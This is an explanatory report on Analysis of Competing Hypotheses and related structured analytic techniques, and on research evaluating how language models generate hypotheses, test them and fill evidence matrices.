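# Language models performing Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and other structured analytic techniques

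## What the techniques are and why language models are asked to perform them

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can check it. Intelligence services teach them to people who must judge foreign events from incomplete and sometimes planted information. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. In ACH, the analyst compares several explanations against the same evidence and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Some analysts now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to propose the explanations, rate the evidence or argue against the leading view.

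In 1998, US intelligence agencies had to judge whether India would soon test a nuclear weapon. Admiral Jeremiah told a news conference that June, after India had tested, that the agencies had reported "there was no indication the Indians would test in the near term". An analyst who starts with the impression that India will hold off, looks for signs of preparation and finds none will feel that the evidence supports that impression. But the analyst would also find no signs if the government planned to test and hid its preparations.

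Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for internal use at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter on his method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), he argues that the agencies in the Indian case confused an unproven hypothesis, which has no evidence for it yet, with a disproved one, which has evidence against it. He says that with ACH the analysts would "certainly" have listed a concealed test among the possibilities. That may be true, but he wrote it after the event, and nobody can check what the analysts would have thought of.

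Heuer writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and see whether the available information supports it. If it does, they stop. Decision theorists call this satisficing, taking the first satisfactory answer without searching for the best one. A related error is anchoring, in which an early suggestion, number or conclusion influences a later judgement. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce describe how analysts who anchor on the first important piece of information make only small changes afterwards. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of the techniques, classes such problems as a "mind-set" challenge, which it traces partly to the limits of the human mind.

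### Heuer's eight steps

ACH has the analyst work on all the answers at once to keep the early answer from settling the matter. Few people can hold five hypotheses in mind and test every report against each of them, so the analyst does the work on paper. The *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* chapter gives the following steps.

1. **Identify the hypotheses.** A group of analysts with different perspectives names every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges how likely it is. Heuer sets no correct number but warns that more than seven may be unmanageable.
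2. **List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis.** The list includes the analyst's own assumptions, and also things that are missing. For each hypothesis the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true, and why it is not visible if it isn't.
3. **Build the matrix.** Hypotheses go across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst works along the rows, taking one item at a time and rating its consistency with every hypothesis.
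4. **Refine the matrix.** The analyst rewords, adds or merges hypotheses, takes out evidence that does not help to separate them, and keeps the discarded items on a separate list.
5. **Draw tentative conclusions.** Now the analyst works down the columns, one hypothesis at a time, and tries to disprove each.
6. **Test the sensitivity of the conclusion.** What happens to it if a few critical items turn out to be wrong, misleading or open to another reading? This is also the place to ask whether an opponent could have planted them.
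7. **Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses**, including the ones that lost.
8. **Name milestones for future observation**, events that would show that matters are taking a different course. Writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain them away later.

The table in step 3, called the evidence matrix, is meant to show the diagnosticity of each piece of evidence, or how well it separates the hypotheses. Heuer gives the example of a fever. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it is little help in identifying the illness because so many illnesses cause a fever.

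His worked example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He invented the evidence for teaching purposes. Cut down to two rows and two columns, the matrix looks like this:

| Evidence | Iraq will not retaliate | Iraq is planning to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation | Consistent | Consistent |
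| Iraqi radio broadcasts to agents become longer or more frequent | Less consistent | Consistent |

The first row has no diagnosticity. Saddam Hussein might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten a strike and do nothing, so his statement is equally likely whether or not he strikes. The second row helps distinguish the hypotheses, because a government planning an operation would have more to tell its agents. The blank record in India looks like good evidence until someone adds a column for a concealed test, which makes it as undiagnostic as the first row.

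Heuer also allows each cell to hold a number, the probability of seeing the item of evidence if the hypothesis is true. The diagnosticity of evidence E for hypotheses H1 and H2 is then the ratio of the two cell values, P(E | H1) / P(E | H2). If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help the analyst choose between the hypotheses. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence should change the analyst's judgment.

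### Why disconfirming evidence comes first

The demand for disproof in step 5 follows from the first row of the table. Evidence that fits a favoured hypothesis is easy to collect because most of it fits the rivals too, so even a long list of it may not help the analyst choose between them. A single item that clearly contradicts a reasonable hypothesis may be enough to reject it, though such items are scarce. People also tend to give more weight to evidence that supports their view than to evidence that weakens it. Heuer therefore has the analyst focus on the minuses. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely, and the number of pluses matters far less.

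Heuer takes the principle of trying to disprove hypotheses from the scientific method, but admits that the method can't be applied in full here. Counting the minuses, which mark evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis, ranks the hypotheses only roughly because some evidence matters more than other evidence.

There is a harder objection. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, point out that the rule discounts supporting evidence and gives no guidance on prior beliefs. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, uses both:

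P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The left side compares the two hypotheses after the evidence has come in. The first bracket is diagnosticity, and the second is how the hypotheses compared beforehand, for example because one kind of event is more common. In ACH, the analyst judges the first bracket, and no step covers the second. This omission matters little when the hypotheses start out about equally likely, but when one starts out far more likely than the others, an analyst can follow all eight steps and still rank them wrongly.

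Heuer wants the analyst, not the matrix, to make the decision. He says that an analyst who disagrees with the matrix must have left something out and should add it. This is sensible advice for an honest analyst with an incomplete matrix, but it also lets someone add rows until the matrix matches a conclusion they reached another way. This report uses "laundering" to mean making such a conclusion look as if it came from an even comparison of hypotheses.

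### The other techniques that models are given

Language models also receive four simpler procedures, which either prepare the ground for a comparison or attack its result.

In a **key assumptions check**, analysts systematically write down and question the assumptions that guide their reading of the evidence. In the Indian case, one such assumption would have been that test preparations would be visible.

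**Devil's advocacy** assigns a person or model to build the strongest case against the leading judgement, whether or not the advocate believes it. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which the technique failed to make people really re-examine their assumptions and in some cases raised confidence in the preferred hypothesis.

In a **premortem**, the team assumes its judgement has turned out to be wrong and writes an account of how that happened. Because the failure is assumed, members can look for causes without first claiming that their colleagues are mistaken.

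In **starbursting**, the analyst takes a topic, such as a ransomware attack on a hospital, and asks who, what, how, when, where and why, leaving the answers for later. *LLM SATs FTW* (Roberts, 2025), the slides of a talk at a cybersecurity conference, quotes the definition from a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, then describes a small tool that has a model write the questions.

### The record with human analysts

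Even when people use them, the evidence that ACH and other structured techniques improve analysis is limited and mixed. US agencies adopted the techniques much more widely after their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but did little to test them. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and specialists in analytic method in 2014 and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Among the older experiments they list, a 2000 study found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two trials and did little in the other. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information so that it confirms what one already thinks, but only among participants with no professional intelligence background. RAND's own pilot review of a small sample of finished reports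 found that those written with structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes, which does not show that they were more accurate.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) reviewed the experimental work and found seven articles describing six experiments. Overall, ACH had little or no benefit for the quality of judgement and may even harm it, though some parts of the procedure might help. Six experiments are few for a method that intelligence services have taught for decades. They are too few to establish that ACH is useless, but the burden of proof is now on its supporters.

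The experiment by Dhami and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of what happens when working analysts use ACH. They recruited 50 analysts who were in training at a UK intelligence organisation and had an average of about 14 months' experience. They randomly chose 25 to receive a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method, while the other 25 worked as they liked and took the training afterwards. All 50 analysts read about a captured man from a fictional region and had to say which of four tribes he came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population (Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%). They also had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. If the 12 facts are independent of one another, Bayes' theorem gives Conda a probability of 46%, Dengo 31%, Bango 15% and Acanda 8%.

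| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took some account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested the sensitivity of the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied one scoring rule consistently to all the evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

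(Some totals for the untrained group are smaller because the researchers could check only those analysts who had left enough of their method on paper.)

Analysts trained in ACH were far more likely than untrained ones to think about diagnosticity and test their conclusions, but they were not right more often. Both groups did only a little better than the one in four expected from guessing. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule of relying on inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, much as the untrained analysts did.

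The task put ACH at a disadvantage in one respect. The published probabilities imply that the 12 facts fit an Acanda man almost exactly as well as a Conda man. The two tribes differ in that Conda has six times as many people, and ACH has no step for using that kind of information. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs from Bayes' theorem when the starting probabilities are as unequal as they were here. A defender of ACH could add that real intelligence questions seldom include population shares. The researchers reply that real problems are also less clear in every other way, and that they see no reason why ACH should handle unclear problems better. That seems a fair answer about weighing evidence, but it doesn't cover step 1, listing the hypotheses, because the task supplied all four. In Heuer's Indian example, the whole failure came from leaving a hypothesis off the list.

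Two of the results are especially relevant to automation. Across both groups, 4 of the 5 analysts who consistently applied their scoring rule chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who did not. Software can apply a rule consistently, so automation might help, although five analysts are too few to support a strong conclusion. However, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, so an audit of those matrices would not have shown how they reached their conclusions.

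### How language models produce text and reasoning

A language model writes a text in order, a small piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that stands before it, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

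P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

The order of steps in an ACH exercise therefore matters. If a model names its favoured hypothesis before filling in the matrix, that hypothesis is part of the input to every rating. A rival hypothesis that appears in the text only after the conclusion cannot have helped to produce it. A post-hoc alternative is a rival of this kind, written down after the conclusion was in effect fixed.

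Developers train reasoning models to write out working, often at length, before giving an answer. Because the working comes first, it can influence the answer, and a rival hypothesis that appears last in the finished report may already have been considered in the working. But the order of the text doesn't show that the working did influence the answer. The model processes the whole question before it writes any working, and that processing may already favour one answer so strongly that almost any working would lead to it. Models are also trained on many texts in which a tidy comparison leads to a conclusion, and they can reproduce that form when the outcome is already settled.

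Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. They test it by changing the prompt or the stated reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Reading the reasoning is not enough, because a fluent model can write a table and a conclusion that agree even if the table did not produce the conclusion. The nine analysts' tables also did not account for their conclusions, but readers could see this because the two disagreed.

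### Why use a model at all

Language models are usually asked to perform structured techniques because the techniques take people a lot of work. Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, complains that they are hard to learn and teach, work best in teams and take too long. An online reference page, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, quotes him as saying that ACH takes teams "hours or even days" and that many teams struggle with it. An analyst working alone, or in a small team with a deadline, is likely to skip it. Almost all the analysts and managers whom Artner and colleagues interviewed had the same complaint, especially about short-deadline work, although advocates answered that using a technique early saves editing time later. A model can immediately produce hypotheses, evidence lists and a filled matrix, at any hour, for someone with no colleagues to brainstorm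 with. There is also an institutional reason, since the techniques help analysts meet official standards such as Intelligence Community Directive 203, which US agencies apply to their written analysis.

Roberts argues that an AI system need only be better than the best human available, and a small security team may have nobody. He does not claim that models should replace analysts. His test is reasonable, but results from human analysts make it harder to pass than it sounds. In the British experiment, untrained analysts using no procedure chose the right tribe about as often as those who used ACH. A model that copied the ACH group would save hours of work without improving accuracy. To justify its use, it would also have to reach better judgements than people do with ACH, or produce a record of its reasoning that a reviewer can trust.

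Both depend on whether the rival hypotheses and ratings had any part in producing the model's conclusion, or whether the model wrote them to accompany a conclusion it would have given anyway.

It is just as uncertain whether the procedure reveals anchoring or hides it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* lists anchoring among the errors that the method counters, on the ground that setting out all the hypotheses before judging the evidence keeps an analyst from anchoring on any one of them. The same page warns that when a model does the whole exercise in response to one prompt, writing the hypotheses primes it before it reaches the evidence. If both claims are right, the step that protects a human analyst can anchor a model, and a reader could not tell this from the orderly table that follows.

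## Generating the alternative hypotheses

An analyst can only weigh hypotheses that are on the list, as the Indian case showed. Suppose three explanations, A, B and C, start out equally likely, and the evidence has a probability of 0.2 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.6 under C. An analyst who lists only A and B gives A a probability of 67% (0.2 / 0.3). With C on the list, A drops to 22% (0.2 / 0.9). The diagnosticity of the evidence for A and B is 2 either way, so the shorter table gives no sign that C is missing.

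### What a good set needs

Each hypothesis must be grounded in specific facts and be testable, meaning that some further observation could count against it. The hypotheses must also differ enough for evidence to distinguish between them, and one of them must be true, which nobody can check while the question is still open.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses six criteria similar to those in this list. Three assess whether each hypothesis rests on facts in the material, goes beyond restating them, and is supported by the evidence offered for it. The other three assess the whole set for its breadth, the distinctness of its hypotheses, and its usefulness for deciding what to investigate next. These aims conflict, since it is easiest to stay grounded by repeating the material and to achieve breadth by speculating.

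Zhong and colleagues read logs of how models produced their hypotheses and found that weaker models often kept to a few familiar directions even when the facts supported more. This is unsurprising because models learn to continue text, and the usual explanation of an outage or an accident appears most often in the training texts. Weaker models also combined several mechanisms into one vague hypothesis that would be hard to test.

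A list of hypotheses can also repeat one idea in different words. Two hypotheses that predict the same evidence get the same ratings in every row, so the second adds a column to the table without testing anything new.

Weak rivals do more damage because ACH favours the hypothesis with the fewest minuses, so an analyst can make almost any hypothesis lead by comparing it only with rivals that are easily refuted. Suppose the three columns of the Indian matrix were that India will hold off, that it has abandoned its nuclear programme, and that it will test tomorrow in front of foreign journalists. The first would win easily, and a reader who saw three filled-in columns would have little reason to suspect that a serious rival was missing.

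### HypoArena: 988 questions without their answers

Zhong and colleagues built HypoArena, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), from documents written by experts. The sources include journal articles, conference papers, company filings with analysts' commentary, engineers' accounts of computer outages and US government accident investigations. Experts write such documents after they have reached a conclusion, so a model that read one would only have to repeat the conclusion.

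GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, rewrote each document as a record of the facts, without the verdict, the hypotheses or the claims about causes. For an accident, it kept the timeline, instrument readings, maintenance history and alarms, but removed the official probable cause. A second agent checked each draft for leaks and sent faulty ones back to be redone. Human experts then reviewed 60 cases, 20 from each of three domains, and passed 92% of them on every criterion.

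Of the 988 cases, 625 are scientific (biomedicine, machine learning and social science) and call for one hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The other 363 are analytical (finance, computer operations and accident safety) and allow any number of hypotheses, each with supporting evidence, so they look much more like the first step of ACH.

One set of facts can support several good hypotheses, so there is no answer key. A model called Seed 2.0 Pro reads the facts and the hypotheses that two competitors produced from them, then decides whose hypotheses are better and by how much. It judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because models that act as judges can favour whichever text comes first. A statistical model then converts the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess, starting from 1,500.

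Domain experts made 1,500 such comparisons to check the judge. Their ranking of the models closely matched the judge's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.97 in finance and 0.85 in social science, but only 0.53 in biomedicine. The experts did not assess any outages or accidents.

When the 15 models wrote their hypotheses in a single pass, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were rated highest, at 1,654 and 1,653, followed by GPT-5.4 at 1,631. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was rated lowest, at 1,290. GPT-5.4 had also built the cases, which may have given it some advantage.

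GPT-5.4 also drew a reference set of hypotheses from each finished document, and these competed anonymously. They finished fourth, behind the three leading models. This doesn't show that those models reasoned better than the investigators, because the judge doesn't know what really happened and the ratings don't depend on whether a hypothesis was correct. The reference set isn't a standard of truth either, since for accidents GPT-5.4 had instructions to approach the case from a different level or angle than the official probable cause. One outside check gives the ratings some support. The reference hypotheses rated 47 points higher on machine-learning papers that a leading conference later accepted than on papers it rejected, though acceptance depends on much more than the quality of a hypothesis.

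### What happened when models could use the techniques

Zhong and colleagues then ran every case again in what they call agent mode, where a model could choose from 12 structured techniques and run several in sequence, passing its notes from one to the next. The techniques included ACH (with a matrix and a ranking by inconsistency score), an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, a premortem, starbursting, chronology, brainstorming and "what-if" analysis, in which the model assumes that a different outcome has occurred and works backwards to explain it.

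The effect varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58. A model's single-pass performance barely predicted how its score would change (the rank correlation was -0.10, where 0 means no relation).

The overall figures don't show how sharply the two kinds of case differ. The table gives each model's change in rating from single pass to agent mode. The last two columns are averages over the three domains in each group, calculated for this report from the ratings that Zhong and colleagues published.

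| Model | All six domains | Analytical (several hypotheses) | Scientific (one hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +144 | +33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +26 | +42 | +10 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | +72 | -34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +9 | +29 | -12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +11 | +4 |
| GLM-5 | +7 | +22 | -7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | +24 | -11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | +24 | -12 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +3 | +36 | -31 |
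| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0 | +18 | -18 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | -5 | +29 | -40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | -28 | -21 | -35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -39 | -10 | -69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | -44 | -34 | -54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -58 | -15 | -101 |
| **Average** | **0** | **+25** | **-25** |

Eleven of the 15 models gained in the analytical domains, but only 3 did in the scientific ones. The average analytical gain is small. If the ratings follow the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 comparisons in 100. Without Kimi K2.5, the analytical average falls to +16.

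The pattern makes some sense because most of the techniques produce rival explanations or attack a leading one, and a task with room for only one hypothesis discards most of that work. But the two groups differ in other ways too. Scientific cases call for a conjecture about research that nobody has done yet, while analytical cases usually concern something that has already happened. Testing the same cases with room for one hypothesis and then for several would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

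A more serious reason for caution is that the analytical gains mostly disappear when the same judge scores each set of hypotheses individually, from 1 to 5 on each criterion. By my calculation, at most 4 of the 15 models scored higher in agent mode. The conflict is clearest for Kimi K2.5 in finance, where its rating from pairwise comparisons rose by 207 points while its average individual score fell from 4.01 to 3.73.

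Zhong and colleagues trust the comparisons more because the direct scores bunch near the top of the scale. That is reasonable, but while bunching would make a benefit harder to detect, it is less clear why it would so often make a benefit look like a loss. The expert check doesn't resolve this, because it ranks the models without separating the two modes. A second judge, MiMo-V2-Pro, produced a similar ranking but judged only single-pass answers. The claim that the techniques help with analytical cases therefore rests on comparisons made by one model.

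The results also provide little evidence about ACH in particular. Models chose and combined their own techniques, and Zhong and colleagues do not publish how often the models used each one, so a model that improved may never have built an ACH matrix.

### Candidate compression

In several of the logs, a model developed a number of plausible hypotheses in its working but included only a few of them in its final answer. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression and saw it particularly in agent mode.

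Leaving rejected hypotheses out of a compressed answer is a problem in ACH, because the final report is supposed to include them. The reader can't tell whether the model examined and rejected a missing hypothesis or never considered it, or whether it had a reason for dropping it.

The published scores are consistent with compression. Zhong and colleagues report a separate score for each criterion only in finance. In that domain, breadth rose in agent mode for 4 of the 15 models, stayed level for 2 and fell for 9, mostly by less than a tenth of a point (own arithmetic). So a library of techniques, several of them meant to widen the search, left the submitted sets of hypotheses about as broad as before. Grounding got worse for 13 of the 15 models, which suggests that models sometimes built on their own notes and strayed from the facts.

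None of this shows how common compression is. Zhong and colleagues describe it as a possible failure seen in some logs, and they don't compare the number of hypotheses in the working with the number in the answer. The techniques may also have produced few new ideas to lose. The judge is told to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loose ones and to treat selectivity as a mark of expertise, so a model that pruned its list sensibly and one that dropped the true explanation could both earn credit for being concise. The judge also has to find the weakest hypothesis in each set, so a list padded with weak rivals should lose marks, but nobody has measured how often models pad their lists.

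### Lists checked against a known cause

Solved cases let researchers check more directly whether the list of hypotheses included the right explanation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 past software failures in driverless mining trucks operated by a Volvo company. Engineers had already repaired all 12, so the researchers could compare each proposed cause with the repair. For each failure, the models received the code from just before the repair, the fault report and a recording from the truck.

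One system for diagnosing failures splits the work among specialist agents, each in its own session. One agent builds fault trees, which trace a failure down through combinations of smaller faults. Another uses looser methods such as asking "why" repeatedly, a third follows the program code, and a fourth looks for recent changes that could have introduced the fault. If the person who reported the failure suggested a cause, a fifth agent examines that suggestion, which the others never receive. Ordinary software stores every hypothesis and proposes which ones to merge. The final ranking combines another model's assessment with the number of specialists who reached the same explanation.

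For comparison, a single agent with the same model (Claude Sonnet 5) and the same tools produced three hypotheses of its own.

| Result over 12 failures | Specialist agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty module named in the top three hypotheses | 11 | 9 |
| Faulty file named in the top three | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty function named in the top three | 6 | 4 |
| Faulty file named in the first hypothesis | 8 | 6 |
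| Median cost per failure | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A difference of two cases in 12 could easily come from chance, as Seegers and colleagues acknowledge. The specialists also used far more computing, typically costing about 8.5 times as much. A fairer comparison would have been to run a single agent eight times and pool all its hypotheses. Without that, we can't tell whether any advantage came from the variety of methods or just from the number of attempts.

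Separate sessions can prevent a narrow set of hypotheses, as one failure shows. A truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeat runs, drove onto it. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its limit and blamed the speed control. The single agent's three hypotheses were all versions of one idea, that the stop was a braking problem. A specialist that had the observation about speed but not the reporter's theory found the actual fault: above a certain speed, the software stopped searching for ground the truck could not drive on.

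Yet that correct hypothesis ranked only third, because just one specialist had found it. Rewarding agreement usually worked well. In eight of the nine cases where at least one of two human experts accepted a hypothesis, the highest-ranked accepted hypothesis had two or more contributors. But all the specialists ran on the same model, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared tendency, and a rule that rewards it will tend to promote familiar explanations over unusual ones. Discarding outside suggestions can also mean losing correct explanations. In another case, only the agent examining the reporter's theory found an explanation that both experts considered fully correct.

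Review by the two experts, both engineers who knew the repair, was a stricter test than matching hypotheses to the repaired code. One expert accepted a hypothesis from the top three in 9 of the 12 cases, and the other in only 4. In three cases the specialists named a file or module that the engineers had changed, but both experts still rejected all the explanations. Even by the more lenient expert's judgment, a quarter of the lists lacked the correct explanation. The experts did not rate the single agent's hypotheses, so there is no comparable figure for it.

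### Coverage in medical diagnosis

Doctors perform their own version of Heuer's first step when they draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, before settling on one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had 37 physicians evaluate written analyses of nine cases designed by senior physicians. Six general-purpose models and three physicians analysed each case, questioning a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The evaluators scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on seven qualities and ranked the nine analyses of each case.

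The average scores for the seven qualities were between 2.8 and 3.4, and diagnostic coverage scored lowest. This suggests that completeness was the hardest part of the task for the whole group. It is not quite direct evidence that models produce lists that are too short, because the averages pool the models' analyses with the physicians', and the top models ranked above most of the physicians. Coverage also included complications of the disease, which are additional problems, not rival explanations.

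Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out which qualities led physicians to rank an analysis higher. Coverage, or how complete the list of diagnoses was, had a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the accuracy of the diagnosis and 0.58 for general clinical acceptability. It was reasonable for the physicians to care more about whether the conclusion looked right, because they had a reference answer. An intelligence reviewer has no such answer, and one who judges mainly by how sensible the conclusion looks will not notice a missing rival hypothesis.

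Several evaluators also complained that models got stuck on one examination result and repeated their questions. A model that stops asking useful questions is unlikely to discover that its list of hypotheses is incomplete.

### Do models look for evidence that would force a new hypothesis?

Analysts often think of new hypotheses when old ones fail, so an analyst who never tries to disprove a favourite has little reason to look for another. Peter Wason's 1960 rule-discovery experiment tested whether people try to disprove their guesses. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they could propose other triples and learn whether those fitted too. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and learn that both fit. The hidden rule was any three increasing numbers, so trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the person's guess, would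 have shown at once that the guess was wrong.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar game. Each of 80 games began with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, one of them the hidden rule. The model then stated a guess and tested a triple, up to 45 times. The researchers called a test compatible if the triple fitted the model's current guess and incompatible if it broke it, and computed

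I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

A ratio below 1 means that the model mostly tested examples that fit its guess. All 11 set-ups, including three Qwen3 models both with and without written working, had ratios below 1, ranging from 0.14 (about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones) to 0.72. The set-ups succeeded in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. Wason's original group of people showed a similar pattern, with a ratio of 1.79 for those whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the rest.

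Choosing compatible tests is not always a bias, because a test that fits the guess can still get a "no" and refute it if the true rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues point this out, and note that their hidden rules were generally broad, which is when such tests are least informative. Success also depends on more than the ratio. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their working first, they solved more games but made proportionally fewer incompatible tests. The largest model's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

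Instructions helped some of the models. One instruction, borrowed from research on people, was to take a property of the last triple and build the next one with the opposite property. Another was to look for two complementary rules at once, so that a "no" for the first meant a "yes" for the second. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but by this report's own calculation, those figures match only the six set-ups that wrote out their working. For the other five, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second. The experiment included no models from 2026, so the current size of the tendency is unknown.

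Training produced more encouraging results. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on its own tests from games played under the "opposites" instruction. The model then solved more number games without the instruction and did better at a different puzzle, which involved working out which objects switch on a machine. A model can therefore apparently learn to look for disconfirmation and do so in at least one new task.

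In all of these games, however, the model gets feedback on every test. A model given a fixed file of intelligence reports gets none. If its first list of hypotheses lacks the true explanation, only the evidence already in the file can reveal the gap, and only if the model treats evidence that fits poorly as a reason to add a hypothesis.

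## Filling in and scoring the evidence matrix

After listing the hypotheses, the analyst has to find evidence, rate each item against every hypothesis and use the ratings to rank the hypotheses. A language model will do all of this in a single reply, and the table will look finished even if the ratings are bad.

### An early matrix from ChatGPT

In June 2023, the national security publication Lawfare published an account of one of the early public attempts to have a language model perform Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. In *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4, Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. They also supplied some background on the war, because the model's training data ended in 2021, before the full-scale invasion.

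The model proposed three hypotheses: Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Russia will fight a conventional war only, or Russia will use nuclear weapons only as a bargaining tool. It listed arguments, marked in a matrix whether each one was consistent with each hypothesis, wrote a conclusion and named milestones to watch for. It judged the bargaining hypothesis the most likely.

Coulthart and colleagues compare the output to an entry-level analyst's first draft, which could prompt someone to refine the hypotheses or look for new sources. That was a fair assessment of a 2023 model, and the flaws in the hypotheses are enough to justify it. If Russia fights with conventional weapons while threatening to use nuclear ones, the conventional-war and bargaining hypotheses are both true, so they aren't mutually exclusive. The bargaining hypothesis is also hard to disconfirm in any matrix, because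 both nuclear threats and the absence of nuclear strikes are consistent with it.

The trial can't show whether the matrix made any difference, because the article doesn't include an answer from GPT-4 to the same question without Heuer's steps. The researchers also note that the background they supplied influenced the arguments. If it described a government that had made nuclear threats and not carried them out, GPT-4 would probably have answered "bargaining tool" with or without the matrix.

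### Where the rows come from

In the Lawfare trial one conversation produced everything. Roberts, whose tools date from 2025, splits ACH into separate queries to GPT-4. His test question was who had planted the XZ backdoor, malicious code that someone hid in a widely used piece of Linux software. An online summary of the post in which Roberts describes the tools gives this sequence:

1. The analyst types in a question.
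2. One query produces a list of hypotheses.
3. For each hypothesis, a separate query produces evidence for and against it.
4. Further queries score each pairing of a hypothesis and an item of evidence from -5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for).
5. The program adds up the scores for each hypothesis and ranks them.
6. The analyst receives a spreadsheet file, adds evidence, changes scores and makes the final decision.

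Roberts uses a single query for starbursting, where the model only has to write questions. He thinks ACH needs the longer sequence because each stage depends on the answers from the one before. Splitting the work also prevents the model from announcing a winner before it fills in the scores, because the ranking comes from adding them up.

The tool differs from Heuer's method in where its evidence comes from. Heuer's analyst also has the hypotheses before listing evidence, but that evidence comes from reports that exist regardless of the hypotheses. In Roberts's sequence, the model supplies the evidence, one hypothesis at a time. If a query asks for evidence that a particular government planted the backdoor, the model will write some. A later query has the same model score that item against the hypothesis it was written to support, so a high score is of very little use to the analyst.

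An analyst can tell that an item is undiagnostic only if the model rates it against every hypothesis. It is unclear from the slides whether Roberts's tool does this or scores each item only against the hypothesis that prompted it. If it does the latter, every row would be incomplete, and a hypothesis could score highest just because it has more items. For example, five items at +3 would beat four, 15 points to 12, even if the fifth were trivial.

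Roberts relies on the final human review to catch mistakes. An analyst can look up a doubtful item and delete it, but it is much harder to notice a report that the model left out. Roberts introduces his results and limitations with "Well it depends…", and his slides include no accuracy figures. Accuracy would be hard to measure on the XZ case because nobody had publicly established who was responsible.

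Giving the model a fixed set of reports is one way to avoid invented evidence, but the model then has to pick out the relevant ones. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, using three intelligence exercises that mix relevant and irrelevant reports. Their system read the reports in order and grouped related ones into "dynamic evidence trees", a kind of memory for the threads of an investigation. They measured how well it selected reports with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected reports that were relevant with the share of relevant reports that were selected, and has a maximum of 1.

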